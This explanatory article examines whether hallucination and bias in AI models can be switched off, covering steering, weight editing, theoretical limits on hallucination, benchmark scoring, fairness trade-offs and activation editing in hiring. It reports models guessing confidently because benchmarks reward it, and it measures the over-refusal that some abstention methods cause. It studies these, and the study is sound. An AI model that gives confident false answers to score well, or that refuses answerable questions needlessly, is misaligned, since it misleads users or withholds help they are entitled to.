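| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 30.7% |

Steering at three times the normal strength cut the average from 29.6% to 19.7%, about a third. Two models improved by more than half, while the two Gemma models hardly changed. The real gain may be somewhat smaller, because the test covered only unanswerable questions that each model had wrongly begun to answer. The table would not count any question that a model had correctly declined but began to answer because of the steering.

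At 1,000 times the normal strength, the effect largely disappeared in eight of the ten models, and only the Gemma models kept improving. That setting is impractical for a deployed service, but the result shows how the mechanism works. Before each step, the model rescales its running list of numbers to a standard size. If one component's output is enormous, it makes up almost the entire list, and rescaling shrinks it to the same size whether it was multiplied by 100 or 1,000. The later layers then receive little besides that component's direction, which in most models is not enough on its own to make the model decline.

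With steering at three times the normal strength, the models also declined 41.5% of the questions that did have an answer, up from 32.0%. If 1,000 customers wrote to the shop and 100 of their questions couldn't be answered from the policy page, steering at these rates would prevent about 10 invented answers and cause about 86 more refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues also turned off the components that promote answering, and the models answered more often. Across all questions, 31.7% flipped from declining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. This seems to happen because a component's label is based on the difference it makes between answerable and unanswerable questions. Without these components, the models lost much of their ability to tell the two kinds apart. In the smaller Qwen model, the AUROC of the margin fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

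Two of the paper's examples show how much the cause can vary from one question to the next. In the first, a Llama model answered yes when asked whether simple tools could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which is an open research question. The answer's margin was 7.94, and a single feed-forward block contributed more than all of it (8.27). In the second, a Ministral model answered a question with a false premise about the Scottish Parliament. The components of the circuit pushed strongly towards declining, but other parts of the model outweighed them. No single component would have been the right one to turn off in both cases.

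Nguyen and colleagues say that their study covers only unanswerable questions. They did not test wrong answers to answerable ones, such as a customer asking a chatbot whether she can return headphones after 40 days.

### Rewriting one fact at a time

Weight editing instead starts with a particular answer that someone already knows is wrong, and corrects it in the weights without retraining the whole model. For example, a model may fail to name Horacio Coppola when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married. ROME, a well-known editing method, works in three steps.

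1. Locate. Researchers take facts the model does know and scramble its internal numbers for the subject's name, so that it loses the answer. They then restore the original numbers at one place at a time and note where this brings the answer back. They usually do this once for each model and make later edits in the layer it points to.

2. Compute the change. In that layer, the name "Grete Stern" produces a list of neuron activations, *k*. A table of weights, *W*, turns this list into the layer's output, *Wk*. The method searches for a different output, *v*, that would make the model answer "Horacio Coppola".

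3. Write it in. The method adds a correction to the weights so that *k* now produces *v*. In its simplest form, the new table is

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*).

ROME uses a refined version that takes account of which activations are common, in order to disturb other facts less.

By the same formula, if another name produces the activations *k′*, the edit changes the layer's output for that name by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k′* ÷ *k*ᵀ*k*, a fraction that measures how much *k* and *k′* overlap. That output stays the same only if the overlap is zero, and superposition makes overlaps common. One edit may do no visible harm, but the unintended changes from a thousand edits add up.

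An edit may also fail to change facts that it should. A person who learns that Grete Stern's husband was Horacio Coppola also knows who Coppola's wife was, but the edit stores only the first fact. A question about Coppola's wife contains his name, which produces different activations from Stern's. If the two sets of activations overlap little, the edit barely affects the answer.

Earlier tests of editing methods reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six of these methods under more realistic conditions. They collected 19,249 questions from three existing sets and edited the answers that a model had got wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, ranging from 1.2% for the worst method to 61.1% for the best. One method, ROME, reached 69.1% on the newer Llama-3-8b. These results are useful progress, but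 they are far below what the earlier tests had suggested.

Most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. The earlier tests used teacher forcing, in which software feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer at each step, even when the model has just written something else. This keeps one wrong word from leading to another. The tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let edited models stop by themselves, many wrote the right answer and then continued with nonsense. One gave the required answer, April 1st, then claimed that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

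Rewording the question could also make an edit fail. On one standard dataset, the success rate under realistic conditions averaged 56% for the original wording and 28% for a paraphrase. On the new questions, the drop was much smaller, from 39% to 35%.

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, as a live service might need to, the methods' average success rate fell to about 9%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, still got 40% of the edited answers right on average, but it preserved only 0.4% to 20% of the answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model. GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights, preserved every unrelated answer, but only about 2% of its edits worked. Later edits also damaged earlier ones, so a correction that worked at first could later fail.

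Newer methods hold up better. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that one of them, AlphaEdit, can handle up to 3,000 sequential edits, and tests methods on as many as 10,000. But it uses the standard datasets, on which earlier results had looked better than they were. Researchers have begun to correct this, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation without teacher forcing a core part of its tests.

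It is also unclear how much the first step, locating the fact, helps. Cavus and colleagues mention earlier doubts about "knowledge neurons", which researchers had identified as where a model stores a fact. Changing these neurons may alter an answer through a more diffuse route, even if the fact isn't stored there. The hallucination experiments give good reason to take these doubts seriously, because H-neurons predict false answers well but barely affect them, and turning off the components that promote answering produced more answers.

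Even a perfect editing method could correct only errors that someone has already found and has the right answer for. The chatbot that gives a million answers a day gets 20,000 of them wrong, and many of those concern facts that nobody has checked. Editing suits a small number of known, persistent errors, such as a false claim about a living person that a model keeps repeating. Replacing the policy page is a quicker and safer way to correct the shop's refund deadline than editing the model.

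### What steering would still need

There are good reasons to expect improvement. The first paper on H-neurons appeared in December 2025, so the field is very young. All of these experiments used open-weight models, most of them small, and a developer with full access to a larger model may find cleaner components. Cutting unsupported answers by a third without retraining would already be useful in a service where a refusal does little harm.

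Nguyen and colleagues got their most promising result by reading the circuit without changing it. They trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components and used it to decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the classifier also beat the models' own choices on two sets of questions that were not used in training. Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable, so these figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%.

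Unlike a selective stop, steering acts on every answer, true or false. A developer could steer only the doubtful answers. MERA, a method Nguyen and colleagues use for comparison, does roughly this by estimating how likely the model is to be wrong and steering only when the estimate passes a threshold. But steering that depends on a detector repeats the detector's mistakes. With the detector that flags 67,000 answers a day, 49,000 of the steered answers would already have been true. If steering stopped a third of the 18,000 false answers it was applied to, 14,000 of the day's 20,000 false answers would still reach customers.

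## The trade between false answers and withheld answers

Detectors and steering deal with false answers that a model already tends to give, but a developer would rather train a model that doesn't give them. This is hard because, according to statistical theory, a model that has learned to predict text well will also produce some false statements. Later training can teach the model to decline instead, but then it usually withholds some right answers as well.

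### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a minimum rate of false statements for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Similarly, if a language model is calibrated, the statements it produces with a probability of one in a million have an average frequency of one in a million in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

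The minimum depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the same source as the training data would give a fact that the training data lack. If the statements are about people's birthdays, for example, the training data contain some birthdays many times and others not at all.

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from the training data, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often they would come up. Suppose the training data contain ten statements. Four give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of someone who appears only once. A statement removed at random has a 3 in 10 chance of giving a fact that the other nine don't contain. The estimated missing mass is therefore 30%, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once.

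A calibrated model must give the unseen statements, taken together, roughly as much probability as they have in real text. But it can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about as high as the missing mass. As a formula, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

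hallucination rate ≥ share of statements seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a large model, and the term before it is tiny if there are vastly more possible falsehoods than truths.

The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which the training data contain no errors, each document states at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt. Real conditions would mostly make the problem worse. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so nothing the model has learned helps it choose between them. That fits what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

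The result also doesn't explain every familiar hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear in many places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest the model's limited capacity may be one cause.

For birthdays, the 300 in the formula is a problem. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so that term alone subtracts 0.82. A later version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, works better here, and it also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer:

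error rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − *δ*

In this version, *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of examples and *δ* is the miscalibration. With 100 million examples, 20% of them about people who appear only once, the minimum is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − *δ* ≈ 0.18 − *δ*.

A perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date for at least 18% of such questions.

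### Giving up calibration

The formulas seem to offer a way out, since a large enough miscalibration brings the minimum down to zero. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself. They use the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of statements absent from the training data. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − *d*,

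hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K* ÷ (*d* × *U*)).

If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, and *d* is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. Almost everything new the model produces is then false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption to show that.

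The result becomes much weaker when Das and Srivastava restate it in terms of missing mass, because they have to divide by *K* + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 30% guarantees a hallucination rate of only 0.00003%. The experiments are also small. Das and Srivastava trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. The models that produced more new text also produced more text that the judges rejected. But the judges (a human labeller and four language models) only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiments tested plausibility rather than truth.

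### Writing and marking

Kalai and colleagues explain a wider range of errors by comparing writing with marking. Imagine a test that asks whether a text is valid. Half of the items come from error-free training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if software marks an item as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ *E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid texts, then

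rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in marking − *V* ÷ *E* − *δ*.

The proof is short, because a model can make only two kinds of mistake in marking.

1. It accepts an error. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1 ÷ *E*. If it accepts 10% of all errors, it must also write those errors at least 10% of the time.

2. It rejects a valid text. If it rejects 10% of the training texts and is calibrated, about 10% of its own writing also falls below the threshold. Valid texts can make up at most *V* ÷ *E* of that writing, so the rest consists of errors.

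In this example, the model gets 10% of the test wrong, but about 20% of what it writes is wrong because the two kinds of error add up, which gives the factor of 2.

Models can give false answers for reasons other than missing facts. A model may be too weak for a task. For example, across ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered 1. Models also copy errors from their training data.

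### Why guessing pays

Training after pretraining should teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than declining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

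They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold, *t*, and penalise wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is above zero if *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 for 0.9. At the 0.9 threshold, an answer with 95% confidence has an expected score of 0.5, and one with 80% confidence has an expected score of −1.

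The shop could choose its threshold in the same way. If a wrong refund deadline costs the shop nine times what a right answer is worth, the chatbot should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. The argument about benchmarks is plausible, but it rests on a survey and a simple proof. It would be more convincing if a developer trained a model with the changed scoring and got fewer false answers.

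### Whether hallucination is inevitable

These results don't prove that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is right, the program never gives a false answer. It would predict ordinary text very badly, but nobody needs it to do that well. The shop could build a similar program with fifty approved answers.

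A system can also look things up. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it is given, because software that can check the answer against the document can filter out contradictions. The checking still has to work, and looking things up doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Their first proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. But this "truth" exists only to contradict the models, and the proof would count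 "I don't know" as a hallucination too. (They also claim that every model fails infinitely often, but the formula they print gives only one failure per model. A different formula would repair this.)

Another of their proofs uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that must always answer yes or no will therefore be wrong infinitely often. A system that can also answer "I don't know" could avoid ever being wrong by running the program for an hour, then answering "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't.

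Mohsin and colleagues' stronger argument is that a finite model can't store every fact. It follows that a model will lack some answers, but not that it must make them up. This supports only a narrower version of the inevitability claim, which is that a system will sometimes be wrong if it has to answer every question. The practical question is how many right answers a system loses when it is allowed to decline.

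### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis' leaderboard page, *All evaluations*, includes AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and may decline to answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't lower the score. The table compares the leaders at the start of October 2026 with those Artificial Analysis listed in early September and in April.

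| 2026 | Best score | Most right answers |
|---|---|---|
| April | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| Early September | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Early October | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and scored 46. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined, or only partly answered, about 10%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two thirds of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. No model got more than 68% right, so Gemini answered at most about 14% wrongly and left at least 18% without a full answer. It leads because it makes fewer errors, even though it gives no more right answers than Fable.

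Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. The benchmark subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer would cost nine points and Fable would score about −130, far below the zero that a model gets for declining everything. (Fable might have declined more often if the instructions had announced that penalty.)

Artificial Analysis also ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate means little unless the model also answers many questions correctly.

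Models answer factual questions more accurately when they can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% right from memory and 73.2% with search, and that GPT-5 went from 55.8% to 77.7%. These are older models, and the two figures for each probably come from different sets of questions, so the gains are only a rough guide to how much search helps. Even with search, each model failed to correctly answer more than a fifth of the questions.

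### What declining costs

To find out how many withheld answers would have been right, Zong and colleagues let a model answer or decline, then made it guess wherever it had declined. They tested two kinds of instruction, along with the simple method of withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence. One instruction tells the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The other, I-CALM, asks for a confidence score, states the points for right, wrong and withheld answers, and adds five principles, such as always telling the truth. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, scaled to 1,000 obscure factual questions.

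| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 |
| Withholding the least confident | 382 | 182 | 436 |

The "I don't know" instruction removed 453 wrong answers, but it also removed half of the right ones. I-CALM removed 317 wrong answers and 89 right ones, a much better ratio, though it left 200 wrong answers in place. The simple confidence threshold did slightly better than I-CALM on this model, but I-CALM did better on the other two models in the comparison.

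Simple instructions also have unpredictable effects. With the one-sentence "I don't know" instruction in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, and a small Llama model answered only 0.2%.

The announced points had some effect, but the model's choices did not match the arithmetic. In a version of I-CALM without the principles, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4. Answering then has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence, and the model withheld 48% of its would-be errors. Raising the penalty to 100 points should have lifted the threshold to 99.4%, but the model still withheld only 47%. When the reward for declining was raised to 40 points instead, it withheld 78%. Declining always scores higher at that reward, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it could get right. Announcing a threshold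 in the prompt may therefore do little until developers train models to respect it, which new benchmark scoring would encourage.

As with the simple threshold, the trade would be far worse on a service where only 2% of answers are false. At the same rates, I-CALM would withhold about 15 right answers for each wrong one. The real ratio would probably be lower, because a model should be more confident on easier questions, but someone would have to measure it on the service itself.

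*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a much better trade. The system combines an instruction to decline with a software gate that blocks an answer if it varies between samples, changes when the question is reworded or shares few words with the source text. It reduced hallucination from 30–50% to 0–4% in three older OpenAI models. Two of the models declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, but the test had only 50 questions, and that 10% is one question out of ten. On the two stronger models, the instruction alone reduced hallucination to 0%, so the gate could not reduce it further.

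When two sources contradicted each other, the gate, used alone, let the two stronger models answer 70% of the questions they should have declined. The models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the gate detected no problem. The shop would have this problem if its files contained both this year's returns policy and last year's.

### Refusal as an off position

Withholding answers below a confidence threshold is the closest thing to a kill switch for hallucination, but its effectiveness depends on how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right. Suppose a chatbot would give 800 right and 200 wrong answers, and the service withholds the 300 with the lowest confidence. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the service would withhold about 240 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and a fifth of the remaining answers would still be wrong. If every wrong answer had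 lower confidence than every right one, the service would withhold all 200 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones.

Training can weaken the link between a model's confidence and whether its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may differ, so a service needs to check calibration again whenever it changes models.

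Even a well-calibrated model will be confident about some errors, and refusing when it is unsure can't stop those. A good chatbot can decline a question that the returns policy doesn't cover, but it will still repeat last year's deadline if the policy page is out of date.

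## Why bias has no off position

The warehouse tool has no neutral output like an unsure chatbot's "I don't know", which at least avoids giving the customer a false answer. If the tool declined to rank the applicants it was least sure about, they would not get interviews, and if most of them came from one group, the bias would grow. Every shortlist gives each group some share of the interviews and some share of the mistakes, so someone has to decide which shares would be fair before anyone can turn the bias off.

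### Two reasonable rules that conflict

COMPAS is a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that both claims were correct and that simple arithmetic connects them.

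Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rated high-risk.

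They are always related by

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the tool gives *pN*(1 − FNR) of them a high-risk rating. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people get a wrong high-risk rating. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the FPR.

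Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 700 | 280 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 175 | 70 |
| Don't reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

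A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B.

An engineer could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making either the reliability of high-risk ratings or the share of missed reoffenders unequal. If the tool also gave wrong high-risk ratings to 17.5% of group B's non-reoffenders, and still missed 30% of that group's reoffenders, a high-risk rating would be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. If the engineer instead lowered group A's false-positive rate to 4.4% and kept high-risk ratings right 80% of the time, the tool would miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in group A and 30% in group B.

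In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearer 2 because COMPAS also had a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants.

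*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. It considers three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in either group. The average score of people who will reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who won't.

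A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let *y* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *x* the average score of people who won't. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

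If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so is the left side, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, where the tool predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to a human judge who estimates risks.

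The base rates may be biased. Risk tools usually count a new arrest as reoffending, so if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will look higher than it is. The formula would still hold, but a rating that predicted arrests equally reliably across groups would not do the same for crimes.

### Someone can still choose

A legislature, a court or an employer can choose one definition of fairness and enforce it. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no definition. US federal agencies made such a choice with the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, not error rates. Choosing a definition gives engineers a target and auditors something to measure.

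But a switch built on that choice removes only one kind of difference, and it may increase another. In the example above, equal false-positive rates meant that the rating was wrong half the time for group B. Someone in group B could reasonably call that biased, even though it meets the definition of fairness the switch is built on.

Some cases are much easier. If two applicants send the same résumé under different names and only one gets an interview, few people would defend the result. Researchers call a decision counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. An off switch looks most feasible for this kind of bias, and the obvious way to build one is to hide each applicant's group from the tool.

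### Proxies

Hiding a person's group, such as their race or sex, from an AI system rarely prevents bias, because other information reveals the group. Characteristics that the law forbids an employer to use against people are called protected attributes, and a feature that stands in for one is called a proxy.

Suppose managers used to interview 30% of applicants from group A and 20% of equally qualified applicants from group B. A company trains a tool on those decisions but leaves out everyone's group. The groups are equally large, and 80% of group A lives north of a river while 80% of group B lives south of it. The tool will learn from postcodes that managers interviewed 28% of northerners and 22% of southerners. If it selects people at those rates, 26.8% of group A and 23.2% of group B will get interviews, so more than a third of the original gap remains. If postcode, school and hobbies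 together indicated the group correctly 95% of the time, about four fifths of the gap would remain.

The company could delete the postcode too, but the postcode may also show who can reach the warehouse for a 5 a.m. shift. A language model reads the whole résumé, so there is no short list of columns to delete. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language models showed demographic bias in hiring through subtle sociocultural markers that remained in anonymised résumés.

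In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The language models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this doesn't prove that the models were reacting to race, but a later part of the study makes it likely.

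Tests that change only a name or a college miss any bias that comes from the rest of the résumé. *PopResume* (2026) also criticises these tests because they can't distinguish the causal paths that produce a difference. Inserting a new name into an existing résumé breaks the usual links between a person's group and everything else on the page.

### Hiding a bias instead of removing it

Researchers have tried for years to remove group information from a model's internal numbers instead of its input. Early work focused on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In these embeddings, job titles such as "nurse" were closer to "she" than to "he". The standard fix was to find the direction that separates male words from female ones and remove it from words that should be neutral.

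Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hid it. After the correction, "nurse" might be equally far from "he" and "she", which was how the methods' designers had measured success. But words with the same gender stereotype still lay close together, and the researchers could recover the gender information from the distances between supposedly neutral words.

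Later methods are more thorough. Karvonen and Marks describe one, LEACE, which makes the average numbers of the two groups identical so no linear classifier can tell them apart, though a more complex classifier might. LEACE also needs dense labels for the attribute, which are often unavailable for the text modern language models read.

Modern models can also appear fair while representing race internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave open-weight models 1,500 pairs of prompts asking for an approval decision, and the two prompts in each pair had different racial associations. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B approved both groups at similar rates, but the difference between their internal numbers for the two groups grew from layer to layer. When the researchers shifted Qwen's internal numbers along that difference, some of its decisions flipped. The same method mostly made Llama's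 output incoherent, so it's unclear whether the difference affects Llama's decisions. A model may represent race for harmless reasons, but the Qwen result means that fair decisions in one test are weak evidence of fair decisions in another.

### Editing race and gender while the model runs

Karvonen and Marks found this weakness in hiring decisions and produced the best evidence so far that a developer can reduce a particular bias. They asked language models to screen job candidates and decide whether to interview them. In one set of tests, they used 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

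The instructions worked in simple prompts, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open-weight models. Then the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

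The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The praise for diversity on Meta's careers page seemed a likely cause, but the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers cut it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence.

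Reading the models' reasoning didn't help either. The researchers checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one.

Their own method, affine concept editing, changes the model's activations in three steps.

1. Find the direction. Researchers run the model on simple made-up texts about people from two groups and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* for race. They do the same for gender.

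2. Find the midpoint. They measure where each group's average lies along *u* and take the value halfway between them, *b*.

3. Set everyone to the midpoint. While the model reads a résumé, software replaces the activations *v* at every token and in every layer with

*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v*·*u* is the reading along the direction. If white-associated texts averaged 3 and Black-associated ones averaged 1, the software would set the reading to 2 for every candidate. Setting it to 0 worked for some models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because 0 was far from the normal values in those models.

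The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the gaps caused by colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using explicit signals in a separate dataset, so the models were probably inferring race from the college. When there was no bias to correct, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

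The cost to general ability varied. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

For three of the four models, this loss is small. Neutralising race comes much closer to a selective stop than turning off hallucination neurons has. This is likely because a model doesn't need a candidate's race to judge a résumé, so neutralising it removes little that is useful. False answers, however, come from the same recall that produces true ones.

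The method still has limits. Someone has to know which attribute to neutralise, and the tests covered only Black and white, male and female candidates, not age, disability or combinations of attributes. As with hallucination probes, an employer that rents its model can't apply the method itself. Most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the method could behave differently in real hiring. The edit aims to make the model treat the same résumé equally under different names. It doesn't equalise interview rates or error rates when the groups' résumés differ.

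### What later tests add

The direction of the bias can change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, using real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Gender bias followed a similar pattern, and one model favoured women by 5.8 points.

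A fixed adjustment in favour of Black candidates would have reduced the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo and increased it in many of its successors. Setting every candidate to a midpoint avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which group the model favours. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. But the prompts in this study didn't describe company culture or tell the model to be selective, and adding those details brought the bias back in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

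Some tests detect no bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise and changed hiring rates by steering along it, but found no significant differences in those rates between demographic groups. Whether a model counts as biased depends heavily on the prompt and the task.

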